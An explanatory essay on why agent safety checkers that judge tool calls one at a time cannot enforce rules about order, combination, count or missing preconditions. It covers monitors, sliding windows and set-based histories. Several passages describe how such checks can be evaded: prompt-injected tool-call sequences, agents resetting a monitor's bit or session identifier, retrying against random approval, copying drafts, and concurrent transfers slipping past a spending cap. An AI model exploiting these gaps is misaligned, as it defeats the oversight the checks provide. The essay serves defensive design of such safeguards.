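# Why the safety of an action sequence cannot be checked one action at a time

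## Actions, traces and approval rules

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email, move money or run a command. A common safeguard, used for ordinary programs long before AI agents, is a checker that approves or refuses each action before it takes effect. This works well when a single action is harmful in itself, such as a command that wipes a disk. But harm can also come from the order, number or combination of actions, or from a step the agent left out. In those cases, the checker can approve every action and the run as a whole can still do damage. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes program behaviour mathematically, has dealt with requirements on whole sequences since the 1970s.

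Suppose an office agent is allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages, but must not send anything after reading the file. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses this rule as its first worked example. One setting he had in mind was Java code that arrives over a network and might read a user's files and pass them on. The agent can also search the web, which is harmless at any point. Here are four short runs.

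| Run | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send, send | permitted | The agent never reads the file. |
| send, read | permitted | The message left before the agent had seen anything confidential. |
| read, send | forbidden | The message could carry the file's contents. |
| read, search, send | forbidden | The search in between makes no difference. |

"Send, read" and "read, send" consist of the same two actions, and only the order separates them.

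Recent work on AI agents includes many rules of this kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a customer-service agent that opens sensitive records before authenticating the customer. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. An allowlist (a fixed list of tools the agent may call) has to include the tools for listing transactions and sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to any account. Fixed limits on the amount and recipient do not help much either, because the right values are known only after the agent has read the transaction history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses attackers who hide commands in the emails and web pages an agent reads, leading it through a series of tool calls that look ordinary individually but do harm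 together.

### The terms, on the office example

An *action* is one step that a checker can see and block. For an AI agent, this is usually a tool call with its arguments. Much of the literature uses the term *event* instead. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues stress that the choice of events determines which requirements can be expressed. If the log records only "file opened", no rule can treat the confidential file differently from other files. Schneider warns that "send" has to cover every way of getting a message out, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Calling the web search harmless, as above, therefore assumes that no search query contains a paragraph of the file.

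A checker can observe some steps that it cannot prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, gives the tick of a clock as an example and shows that a checker can still take such steps into account in its verdicts. One rule in the paper forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The checker cannot stop the failure or the clock, but it can observe both and block the logins. In the office example, a colleague might paste a page of the confidential file into the agent's chat. Checking the agent's tool calls cannot prevent that, but the checker can count the paste as a read and refuse messages from then on.

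A *trace* is the sequence of actions in one run, and a *prefix* is any initial part of it. Here $\Sigma$ is the set of actions {read, send, search}, $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of them, and $\tau a$ is the trace $\tau$ followed by the action $a$. The trace "read, search, send" has four prefixes: the empty trace, "read", "read, search" and the whole trace. The violation occurs at the last action, and no later action can undo it.

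A *sequence property* is a set of permitted traces. For the office agent it is

$$P = \{a_1 \dots a_n \in \Sigma^* : \text{there are no } i<j \text{ with } a_i = \text{read and } a_j = \text{send}\}.$$

$P$ excludes one of the nine possible traces of two actions and seven of the 27 possible traces of three actions. The same set can be written as the pattern `(send | search)* (read | search)*`, where the asterisk means "any number of times". All the sending comes in the first part and all the reading in the second.

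The literature calls such a set a trace property, or just a property. A requirement is a property only if each trace can be judged on its own, whatever other traces the system could have produced. For example, the requirement that nobody can infer a secret from the agent's messages is not a property, because it depends on what the agent would have sent had the secret been different. Bartocci and colleagues also distinguish a property from the text that describes it, which may be ambiguous if it is in English. "Must not send after reading" doesn't specify whether the ban ever lapses. Under the set $P$, the ban lasts to the end of the trace, but whether a failed attempt to open the file counts as a read still depends on what the checker records.

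An *approval rule* approves or denies each proposed action before the agent carries it out. In Basin and colleagues' setup, a checker can use at most the trace so far and the proposed action, so an approval rule is a function $A(\tau, a)$ whose value is either "permit" or "deny". For the office agent, the obvious rule permits $a$ exactly when $\tau a$ is still in $P$. A *memoryless rule* ignores $\tau$ and gives each proposed action a fixed verdict, $A(\tau, a) = f(a)$. Allowlists are memoryless, and so is a filter that checks the recipient and text of each message with no record of earlier steps. Such a filter might catch a pasted page but would probably miss a paraphrase. If actions are identified only by the names read, send and search, there are eight memoryless rules, and every one that blocks "read, send" bans reading or sending outright.

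Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a *monitor* as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A practical monitor reads the trace one action at a time and stores only a small summary of it, the *monitor state*, which it updates as it goes. One bit is enough for the office agent. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads the file. On "read, search, send", the bit changes to 1 at the read and is still 1 when the agent proposes to send, so the monitor denies the message. Schneider represents this monitor as an automaton with two states. Only actions that the agent carries out should change the bit. Otherwise, an agent that tried to read the file and was refused would be blocked from sending, even though it never saw the file. Tiffany and colleagues have the reverse rule, that the agent may send an email only after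 it has read the inbox, and one bit is enough for that too.

Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The office example needs the third because an agent that has not yet broken the rule could still read the file and then send a message. Until a violation occurs, the correct verdict is therefore "inconclusive" rather than "true".

### States, rewards and the agent's policy

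A checker can block actions without any account of how the agent picks them. Training does need one, and the standard account is the Markov decision process, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lays out. At each step the agent is in some *state* and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and finds itself in a new state. The *transition* probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$, given the present state $s$ and action $a$. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected *return*, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

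$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

The agent's *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Schneider, Basin and Tiffany all use "policy" for what a checker enforces. From here on, "rule" means what a checker enforces, and "policy" means only $\pi$.

Suppose the office agent can take three actions and discounts future rewards by $\gamma$. Reading the file for the first time gives a reward of 2, each message sent before reading gives 1, each message sent after reading gives −10, and everything else gives 0. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts (the textbook calls such an agent "myopic"), so the agent reads first and then does nothing that changes its total of 2. With $\gamma = 1$, it sends two messages and then reads, for a total of 4. The agent switches from reading first to reading last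 when $\gamma$ rises above $1/2$. Both agents keep the rule, since neither sends a message after reading, but they read at different times even though the immediate reward for reading is 2 in both cases.

The *Markov assumption* is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The textbook's advice is to treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The office agent's state must therefore include whether the agent has read the file and how many actions remain. If the state leaves out whether the agent has read the file, "send" has a reward of 1 in some runs and -10 in others, and a policy that depends only on the state cannot treat the two cases differently.

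This is the same bit that the monitor stored. As Tiffany and colleagues describe the usual design, the program that runs an AI agent gives the language model the history of tool calls and their results at every step. None of these works puts it quite this way, but the comparison suggests that a checker may have no record that the agent opened the file, even when the agent still has the file's contents.

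### Detecting, blocking and training

People often speak of "enforcing" a rule on an agent without saying which of three jobs they mean.

Detecting a violation means finding it in a trace, possibly long after it happened. Runtime verification is the field that checks the runs of a system against stated properties. As Leucker and Schallhart define it, the field covers detecting violations but not responding to them. A monitor can work offline, on recorded traces, or online, while the system is running. If an auditor finds "read, send" in last night's log, the message has already been sent, but the finding can still help someone limit the damage or repair the system.

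To block an action, a checker must judge it before it takes effect and be able to stop it. Schneider's mechanism terminates the program. Sapien, the system built by Tiffany and colleagues, returns the refusal to the agent, which can then try something else. Either way, the checker must receive every relevant action, and the agent must be unable to change what the checker has stored. An office agent that could reset the bit to 0, for example, would be free to send. Under those conditions, blocking does not depend on the agent behaving well. Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker who can make the agent propose any tool call.

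Training changes the agent's policy, with the aim that it should seldom or never propose the forbidden action in the first place. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of constraints on traces for all three jobs, which makes the differences easy to see. Their constraints score finished traces, they gate tool calls before execution, and the score serves as a training reward. Each constraint has a weight, and the score of a trace is

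$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}.$$

Suppose there were ten constraints of equal weight and one of them was "no sending after reading". This example is hypothetical, since the paper's own constraints concern the order, number and arguments of tool calls. A run that leaked the file but did everything else properly would score 0.9 on $C$. Because $C$ makes up half of the reward in the paper's training set-up, the leak would lower the agent's reward by only 0.05 out of a possible 1. The same constraint, enforced as a strict block, would have stopped the message. A designer can raise the constraint's weight, but the agent may still earn more total reward by violating it.

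Some constraints can be used for scoring and training but not for blocking. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. No single tool call breaks this rule, because the citation may still come later in the run, so they check such constraints only after the run ends. One of their blocking modes refuses a call with a warning, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it unchanged.

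### "Safety" as a technical term

In this literature, a safety property is a property of sequences that requires, in Leslie Lamport's informal description, that some "bad thing" never happens. If the bad thing does happen, it must show up in a finite part of the trace, and nothing later can undo it. It need not be harmful, although in everyday speech a safe agent is one that does no harm. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a requirement that a traffic light never shows yellow immediately after red.

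The technical sense of safety leaves out much of what the everyday sense includes. Schneider describes a rule for an online seller: once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A seller who takes the money and then stops acting has kept the rule. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien provides safety but not liveness (roughly, a guarantee that something good eventually happens). If a planted instruction causes the agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no unauthorised tool call, so Sapien does not intervene.

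### What it would take for single verdicts to be enough

Basin and colleagues give two requirements for any mechanism that blocks actions. It is *sound* if it prevents every run that breaks the rule, and *transparent* if it never stops a run that follows the rule. Forbidding the office agent to send messages would be sound, but it would also stop the harmless run "send, read". Approving every action would be transparent, but it would prevent no violations.

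With both requirements in place, the question about judging actions one at a time becomes exact. For which sequence properties $P$ is there a function $f$ on single actions such that, for every trace $a_1 \dots a_n$,

$$a_1 \dots a_n \in P \iff f(a_1) = \dots = f(a_n) = \text{permit}\,?$$

"Never send to an outside address" is such a property, because $f$ can check the address on each message, but "never send after reading" is not. When no such $f$ exists, the remaining question is how much a checker must store about the past, or work out about the future, for its verdicts on individual actions to determine the verdict on the trace.

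## What an approval rule without memory can enforce

A memoryless rule $f$ always gives the same action the same verdict, so the set of actions it permits describes it completely. Let $A$, written without arguments, be that set. Many older security systems work from such a set. For example, a *capability* is a token that a program presents to show what it may do, and *HCAP* (2018) describes traditional capabilities as capturing "a static set of authorized permissions". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* names several defences for AI agents that test one call or one prompt at a time, although developers can add memory to some of them with custom code.

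### The limit and its proof

Suppose an agent faces $f$ and may propose whatever it likes. It can complete the trace $a_1 \dots a_n$ exactly when $f$ permits every action in it, which means that every $a_i$ lies in $A$. The traces it can complete are therefore all the finite sequences built from $A$, in any order and with any repetition. That set is $A^*$. A sound rule lets nothing through that lies outside $P$, so $A^* \subseteq P$. A transparent rule stops nothing that lies in $P$, so $P \subseteq A^*$. Putting the two together,

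$$f \text{ enforces } P \text{ exactly} \iff P = A^*.$$

A denied action never enters the trace, so it doesn't matter whether the checker ends the run or returns a refusal and lets the agent continue.

The result is implicit in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004), which orders rules by how much of the past they track and puts memoryless rules at the bottom. Fong treats a memoryless rule as an automaton with a single state. Each action either leads back to that state or has no transition, so the automaton cannot record past actions.

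Testing a given $P$ requires checking only one set $A$. If $P = A^*$, then each action in $A$ is a permitted trace on its own, and no other action occurs in any permitted trace, so $A$ must be the set of actions that occur in at least one permitted trace. $P$ passes if it contains every sequence of those actions, including sequences with repeats. For example, if $x$ and $y$ each occur in some permitted trace, $P$ must contain "x, y", "y, x", "x, x", "x, y, x" and so on. One missing sequence is enough to rule out every memoryless rule. The office agent's $P$ contains "send, read" but not "read, send", so no memoryless rule can enforce it.

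Checking pairs can show that a property fails but not that it passes. Suppose an agent may disclose any two of a patient's birth date, postcode and sex, but not all three, because together they could identify the patient. If the order of disclosure makes no difference and repeating an item does no harm, every arrangement of two of these actions is fine, and the failure appears only when all three are combined.

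The theorem makes two assumptions, both of which Fong discusses for monitors in general. One is that the set of actions is fixed. If the log recorded "send after reading" and "send before reading" as different actions, a memoryless rule could ban the first, but the program writing the log would have to keep a record of the read. Numbering the steps is not enough, because "send at step 2" does not show whether step 1 was a search or a read.

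The other assumption is that the agent can take the actions in any order. If the office shut down its mail server every evening before anyone could open the confidential file, approving every action would enforce the policy exactly, because "read, send" could never happen. More generally, if $\Psi$ is the set of traces that the environment makes possible, a memoryless rule only has to satisfy $A^* \cap \Psi = P \cap \Psi$.

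### Four patterns that fail the test

| Pattern | Example | Permitted traces | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden order | Never send after reading the file. | "send, read" | "read, send" |
| Forbidden combination | Never open the files of two competing banks. | "open A" and "open B" | "open A, open B" |
| Missing precondition | Never sell shares without prior approval. | "approve, sell" | "sell" |
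| Excess count | Refund an order at most once. | "refund" | "refund, refund" |

In each row, every action in the forbidden trace also occurs in a permitted one.

The order of actions doesn't matter in a forbidden combination, so opening bank B's files and then bank A's is just as bad as the reverse. Fong's main example is the Chinese Wall rule, which stops a consultant from advising one company while holding inside knowledge of a competitor. The consultant may at first open any company's files. After opening one company's files, the consultant may no longer open its competitors' files, but may still open those of companies in other lines of business. Another of Fong's examples sorts programs by what they have done so far. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files, while an editor that has read those files may not open a connection.

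A missing precondition is harder to see in a log, because the forbidden trace may be a single action that looks normal. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for a checker that Amazon sells, gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares in the same stock. The call to sell is identical with and without the approval. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose two similar rules. A high-risk agent needs a human's approval before it acts outside the organisation, and any agent must run a check for personal data before accessing such data.

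Repeating a single action, such as "refund", can exceed a limit even when each refund would be acceptable on its own. Limits on calls, money spent and the length of a run are all of this kind.

Practical rules often mix these patterns, as in "never send after reading the file unless a manager has approved the message". Some rules fail the test for a different reason. Elkoussy and Perez's rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation permits "search, cite" but not "search" alone, so no approval rule can enforce it, even one that remembers past actions.

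Checking an action's content more closely helps only when safe and unsafe actions differ in content. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent read confidential deal data before writing it. If the email only suggests that now would be a good time to buy, the same words could be harmless from an agent that had not read the data.

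### The cost of a ban

A memoryless rule can still prevent any of these violations by forbidding more than it needs to. For example, an agent with no email tool will never email anything after reading a file, but it also can't send meeting reminders. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always enforces a weaker one, but that it also stops harmless runs, and in the extreme case stops all of them. Kaptein and colleagues' statement that access control "cannot prevent action sequences" is therefore a little too strong.

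We can calculate the size of this loss for the office agent, whose three actions we call read, send and other. There are $3^n$ sequences of exactly $n$ steps. We count the permitted ones by grouping them by where the first read occurs.

- If the agent never reads, each step is send or other, which gives $2^n$ sequences.
- If the first read is at step $k$, each of the $k-1$ earlier steps is send or other, and each of the $n-k$ later steps is read or other. That gives $2^{k-1} \cdot 2^{n-k} = 2^{n-1}$ sequences, whatever $k$ is.

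Since $k$ can take $n$ values, the total is

$$2^n + n \cdot 2^{n-1} = (n+2)\,2^{n-1}.$$

For ten steps the results are as follows.

| Rule | Sequences approved | Forbidden ones approved | Permitted ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember whether the agent has read the file | 6,144 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban reading | 1,024 | 0 | 5,120 |
| Ban sending | 1,024 | 0 | 5,120 |
| Approve everything | 59,049 | 52,905 | 0 |

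Either ban keeps one sixth of the permitted sequences. For runs of $n$ steps, the share is $2/(n+2)$, which falls to one in fifty at 98 steps. The count treats all sequences as equally likely and equally useful, which isn't true of any real agent's runs. An agent that reads the file once a year would lose very little from a ban on reading. But the count shows that the gap between a memoryless rule and a rule with one bit of memory widens as runs get longer.

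Neither ban is better than the other, because each permits safe sequences that the other stops, such as "send, send" under the ban on reading and "read, read" under the ban on sending. A memoryless rule that permits everything either ban permits also permits "read, send", which is a violation. So there is no best memoryless rule for this property, only two that cannot be loosened without permitting a violation. With memory there is a best rule, which approves an action whenever the trace so far plus that action is still in $P$.

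The number of choices grows quickly with the number of forbidden orders. Suppose a workplace has five pairs of actions, each with its own forbidden order and no action in common. A sound memoryless rule must block at least one action from each pair, so there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to block as few actions as possible. The least harmful choice depends on what the agent has to do that day.

Tiffany and colleagues measured something close to what a rule loses by having no memory. They had a language model write an allowlist of tools for each task and compared it with Sapien, whose rules depend on earlier calls. The model faced an "all-or-nothing" choice about a tool such as sending email, and it often withheld the tool if the user's request didn't explicitly call for it. The security comparison assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent. On AgentDojo, a set of mostly short tasks, allowlists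 ruled out 82.7–86.8% of attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien ruled out 93.2–95.2%. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task itself required, allowlists ruled out 32.4% and Sapien 64.6% with one model. Not all of the difference comes from memory, because the allowlists checked only tool names, while Sapien also checked arguments, which a rule without memory could do too.

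Despite their limits, approval rules without memory have advantages. Cedar, a language that Amazon developed for writing access rules, gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), both auditing and automated proofs about the rules rely on this. Rules in Dogwood, the extended language, can refer to past actions, but those that do can't be analyzed with Cedar's automated tools and can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows.

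### Random approval

One might hope to soften the choice between two bans by approving some actions only some of the time. Let a memoryless rule permit each action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, drawn afresh for every proposal. If the agent proposes the actions of a trace one after another, the chance that all of them get through is

$$p(a_1)\,p(a_2) \cdots p(a_n).$$

Because a product does not depend on the order of its factors, "send, read" and "read, send" are approved with the same probability, whatever values the designer chooses. If $p(\text{read})$ and $p(\text{send})$ are both one half, the harmless run and the leak each succeed a quarter of the time. To stop the leak for certain, the designer has to set one of them to zero, which again bans either reading or sending.

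Random approval is even weaker if the agent can retry. If the checker approves a message one time in ten, an agent that proposes it 20 times gets it through with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

A designer could instead toss a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to ban reading or sending for the whole run. This blocks every leak, but it also blocks every other run that contains both actions, such as "send, read". Averaged over the 6,144 permitted ten-step sequences, the chance of getting through is still one in six.

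Randomness causes another problem, even when the rule considers the past. Kaptein and colleagues require a rule's decisions to be deterministic, because otherwise the same run could lead to different decisions on different days, and an auditor could not reproduce them from the log. They have in mind the common practice of asking one language model to judge another. A model that judges each call without any history, and whose answers vary at random, is a random memoryless rule in the sense above. The limit no longer applies if the model is given the history, because the rule then has a memory.

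### Rules that look at the state of the world

A checker that stores nothing can still look up current data before it decides. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python functions that read the arguments of a proposed tool call and the current contents of a database. Since an agent's earlier actions may have changed the database, these checks can approve a call at one time and reject the same call at another.

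Whether this is enough depends on what the visible state records. Let $s(\tau)$ be what the checker can see of the world after the trace $\tau$, and let the rule be a function $g(s, a)$ of that state and the proposed action. Assume that every prefix of a permitted trace is itself permitted, as it is for the office agent. Then some $g$ enforces $P$ exactly if and only if, for all permitted traces $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and every action $a$,

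$$s(\tau) = s(\tau') \implies (\tau a \in P \iff \tau' a \in P).$$

If the condition fails, two permitted histories lead to the same visible state $s$, but the next action $a$ is acceptable after only one of them. The rule cannot enforce this because it gives the same verdict whenever $s$ and $a$ are the same. If the condition holds, $g(s, a)$ can be the verdict that is correct for $a$ after every permitted history leading to $s$. When the visible state never changes, $g$ depends only on the action and is an ordinary memoryless rule.

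The condition holds in this mailbox example. Suppose the office agent may send each draft at most once. The call "send draft 7" looks the same the second time as the first, so a rule that sees only calls cannot enforce this limit. But the mail program marks draft 7 as sent, so a checker that looks for the mark can deny the second call without any memory of its own. This works only as long as the agent cannot clear the mark. The limit also applies to drafts rather than their text, so if the agent copies draft 7 into a new draft 8, the copy has no mark and can be sent.

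The same mailbox cannot help the checker enforce "never send after reading the file". It holds the same messages with the same marks after "search" as after "read", but sending is acceptable only after "search". The file usually looks the same too, since reading it does not change its contents. The checker would need a separate log of who opened what.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing record by keeping a label for every file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then proposes the first upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but the checker has to allow the first and deny the second. When the agent copies the inventory, the report takes on the label "Sensitive", and the rule permits uploads only of files labelled "Public". If the agent passes the inventory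 through several temporary files first, each copy gets the same label.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's working memory and raises it when the agent reads a sensitive file. This label serves the same purpose as the single bit in the office example. Copying a file does not raise the label, because the contents never reach the language model. The agent can therefore copy the inventory and still upload an unrelated public file.

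The *call stack* of a running program is an older example of a state that does not keep a full history. It lists the procedures that have started but not yet finished. Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime can decide whether to allow a sensitive operation by checking which procedures are on the stack. Fong proves that no rule of this kind can enforce "procedure b must not run once a has run". After a has started and finished, the stack is empty, as it was at the beginning. Since b may run at the beginning, the rule must also let it run after a. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann explain that, in practice, untrusted code that has already left the stack can still influence what a sensitive operation does. Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), call stack-based mechanisms "inherently partial".

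Developers of AI agents already use recorded state to work around the limits of memoryless languages. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls Cedar "stateless by design" and notes that developers often pair it with a store of facts about users and resources. One rule in *OpenKedge* (2026) forbids an agent with a low trust score from updating a record if a human changed it within the past hour. The rule depends on the order of events, and Cedar can express it because the surrounding system supplies the time since the last human change with every request. Dogwood generalizes this approach. InfoQ explains that Dogwood's interpreter answers a question about the past and puts the answer into a field of the request, which Cedar then evaluates.

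An administrator could also change the set $A$ during a run, for instance by withdrawing permission to send once the agent has read the file. Each check would still be memoryless, but the administrator would have to know about the read. In the setting of *HCAP*, the administrator is a central server, which would have to revoke and reissue capabilities each time the relevant history changed.

A checker's state can hold the right kind of record and still omit actions the rule needs to count. In AWS's checker, each session starts with an empty history, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that can choose its own identifier can reset a limit on its calls. A record can also omit actions that haven't finished. InfoQ retells an example from Amazon's announcement in which a rule caps total transfers at \$5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of \$2,000 at the same moment.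 If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero when it checks each request, and all three go through. The rule would deny the third if it added up requests instead.

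## What a short window or an unordered record of past actions adds

A checker can also keep part of an agent's history, such as its last few actions in order or an unordered record of all its actions. Each kind of record lets the checker enforce some rules that the other does not, but neither is enough for some simple rules.

### The last few actions

Suppose the verdict depends on the proposed action and the $k$ actions just before it:

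$$A(\tau, a) = f(\text{last}_k(\tau), a).$$

A checker that sees the current action and the $k$ actions before it is memoryless when $k = 0$. With $k = 1$, it can enforce rules such as "never send in the step right after reading" or "pay only in the step right after a confirmation".

No value of $k$ is large enough to enforce the office agent's rule, which bans sending at any time after a read. Suppose one agent reads the file and then searches $k$ times, while another searches $k+1$ times. When each proposes to send a message, the window holds only $k$ searches, so both messages get the same verdict, although only the first agent's could leak the file. Counting steps doesn't help, because both agents have taken $k+1$ actions.

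McNaughton and Papert introduced such sets of sequences in 1971. Lambert (2025), in *On the Structure of Sets Testable in the Strict Sense*, calls a set *strictly k-local* if a sequence belongs to it exactly when every block of $k$ adjacent symbols is on a fixed list, where special symbols mark the start and end of the sequence. Here a block includes the proposed action, so a window of $k$ past actions corresponds to blocks of length $k+1$.

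Lambert also gives an equivalent test based on swapping endings. Suppose two permitted traces $\alpha x \beta$ and $\gamma x \delta$ share a stretch $x$ of at least $k$ actions. A rule with a window of $k$ must then also permit $\alpha x \delta$, because by the end of $x$ the window contains nothing from before $x$. For the office agent, let $x$ be $k$ searches. "Read, $x$" and "$x$, send" are both permitted, but swapping their endings gives "read, $x$, send", which is a leak.

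On short runs a window can still come close to the exact rule. We can compare two ways of using it:

- The lenient rule denies a message if the window contains a read. It never stops a harmless run, but an agent can leak the file by waiting.
- The strict rule also denies any action that would push the latest read out of the window. After its first read, the agent has to read the file again at least once every $k$ actions. The window then always contains a read, so nothing leaks, but the rule stops many harmless runs and makes the agent reopen a confidential file for no other purpose.

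Of the 59,049 ten-step sequences of read, send and other, the office rule permits 6,144. The two window rules make the following errors.

| Window $k$ | Forbidden sequences the lenient rule approves | Permitted sequences the strict rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,567 | 4,097 |
| 3 | 1,233 | 1,088 |
| 5 | 120 | 160 |

A window of nine actions makes the lenient rule exact because it covers every earlier action in a ten-step run. An agent under an attacker's control can pick one of the 120, so even this small number is a risk.

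Beauquier and Pin, in *Languages and scanners*, add a memory to the window. Their *scanner* slides a window along a sequence, records which blocks of actions occur, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on that record. The basic version ignores the order of the blocks and how often each occurs. A scanner still cannot find leaks in a finished log. For example, one run could have $k$ searches, a send, $k$ searches, a read and $k$ more searches, and a second run could be the same with the send and the read exchanged. No block of $k$ actions contains both the send and the read, so the two runs have exactly the same blocks. The scanner must therefore accept both or reject both, although only the second run sends after reading.

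A checker that consulted the same record before every action would catch the leak. When the agent proposes to send, everything in the record has already happened, so the checker can detect a read in any earlier block even though the record is unordered.

### The set of past actions

In the shallow history automata that Fong defines, the checker's state is the set $H$ of actions it has approved so far, and approving $a$ changes $H$ to $H \cup \{a\}$. To enforce the office rule, the checker denies "send" whenever $H$ contains "read". An auditor who received only the final set {read, send} could not tell whether the agent had leaked anything, because the set does not record which action came first.

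The Chinese Wall rule bars a consultant who has opened a client's files from opening the files of that client's competitors. Enforcing it requires only an unordered record of the consultant's past actions. The example below applies the rule to two banks and an oil company.

| Already opened | Proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Bank A | permit |
| Bank A | Oil Company | permit |
| Bank A, Oil Company | Bank B | deny |
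| Bank A, Oil Company | Bank A again | permit |

Order matters in one respect, because once the consultant opens one bank's files, they may never open the other's. The set still records which bank they chose, since only that bank can be in it. Fong notes that Brewer and Nash, who first formulated the rule, had already observed that the set was enough.

The *low-water-mark rule*, which Fong takes from Biba's work on data integrity, protects trusted data from untrustworthy sources. Every program and file has a trust level. A program may read any file, but reading one with a lower level drops the program to that level. It may write only to files at or below its current level. Suppose an agent and the payroll database both start at level 3, and a web page is at level 1. The agent may update the payroll and then read the page, but reading the page drops it to level 1, so it may no longer update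 the payroll. A further condition stops it from launching a more trusted program to make the update instead.

The agent's level is the minimum of its starting level and the levels of everything it has read. A minimum does not depend on order or repeats, so the set of past reads determines the agent's level.

Abadi and Fournet use an intersection in the same way, as a remedy for the gaps in stack-based checks. Each piece of code has fixed rights that depend, for example, on where it came from. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates the *current rights*:

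$$\text{current rights} \leftarrow \text{current rights} \cap \text{rights of this code}.$$

In their example, a trusted library calls a procedure `m` and then tries to delete a file named `s`. An attacker may have supplied `m` and used it to change `s`. By the time the library requests the deletion, `m` has left the call stack, so a check of the stack would find only trusted code. But if `m` had no right to delete files, the current rights no longer include deletion, and the request fails.

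Rights removed from this record never return automatically. One untrusted helper reduces the rights of everything that runs afterwards, even if the helper did nothing wrong. Pistoia and colleagues describe history-based control as safe but warn that it may block authorised code. To address this, Abadi and Fournet let code restore rights explicitly, up to its own fixed rights. The order then matters again, because restoring rights before an untrusted procedure runs has a different effect from restoring them afterwards.

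A set also doesn't record how many times an action occurred. The checker can enforce "refund at most once" by denying a refund if $H$ already contains one, but it can't enforce "refund at most twice", because $H$ is the same after one refund as after two. Beauquier and Pin have a version of the scanner that counts occurrences of each block and stops counting at a threshold. A checker could count actions in the same way. To enforce a limit of two refunds, it would only need to distinguish zero, one, and two or more.

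### Rules that need some of the order

Fong uses an artificial rule on four actions to prove that storing the set of past actions, without their order, is not always enough to enforce a rule. The permitted sequences are "a, b, c, d", "b, a, d, c" and all their prefixes, so the order of the first two actions fixes the order of the last two. The stored set is {a, b} after both "a, b" and "b, a". From this set, the checker has to permit c because of "a, b, c, d" and d because of "b, a, d, c". It therefore also permits "a, b, d", which the rule forbids.

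A more practical example is the rule "publish a document only if someone has approved it since the last edit". The agent may publish after "edit, approve" but not after "approve, edit", though the set of past actions is {edit, approve} in both cases.

Fong handles such cases by letting the checker erase entries. In the publishing example, it would delete "approve" from the set whenever the agent edits the document. He uses this for an *assured pipeline*, in which data must pass through a series of procedures, each of which may run only right after certain others. If no procedure can occur twice, the plain set is enough to work out which one ran last. The plain set is not enough if reviewers can send a document back for another round of redaction, but a checker can still enforce the order by keeping only the latest procedure for each document.

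A checker that stores an unordered set of past actions cannot enforce every rule, even if it can erase entries. Fong's proof uses the eight possible sequences of three actions, each a or b, and a rule that sets a different limit on how many more a's may follow each sequence. The checker can store only four sets: the empty set, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. At least two of the eight sequences must therefore leave the same set, so the checker cannot apply the correct limit to both.

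### Ordering records by the information they keep

Fong describes any record as a function $\alpha$ from traces to stored values, with one condition:

$$\alpha(\tau) = \alpha(\tau') \implies \alpha(\tau a) = \alpha(\tau' a).$$

The checker can update the record from its current value and the new action, without going back to the full trace. If one record distinguishes every pair of traces that another does, and some others, it can enforce every rule that the other can and at least one more. Ordered this way, records form a *lattice*, which means that any two records have a least detailed record that contains the information in both, and a most detailed record that contains only what they share. The full history is at the top, and a memoryless rule, which distinguishes no traces, is at the bottom.

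Recording the set of past actions makes it possible to enforce more policies than checking each action alone, but fewer than recording the full ordered history. The same is true of recording the call stack, though the two records enforce different policies. A set can enforce "b must not run once a has run", which the call stack cannot. Only the call stack can enforce "b must not run while a is running", because once a has started and finished, the set is the same whether or not a has started again.

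Fong does not discuss sliding windows, but they meet his condition, because the last $k$ actions and the new one determine the next window. Windows and sets are also incomparable, meaning that each can enforce a rule the other can't. The office rule requires a set. "Never send in the step right after reading" requires a window, because "search, read" and "read, search" leave the same set, but the agent may send only after "read, search". Keeping both records is still not enough to enforce the publishing rule. If the agent does $k$ searches after either "edit, approve" or "approve, edit", it ends with the same window and the same set in both cases.

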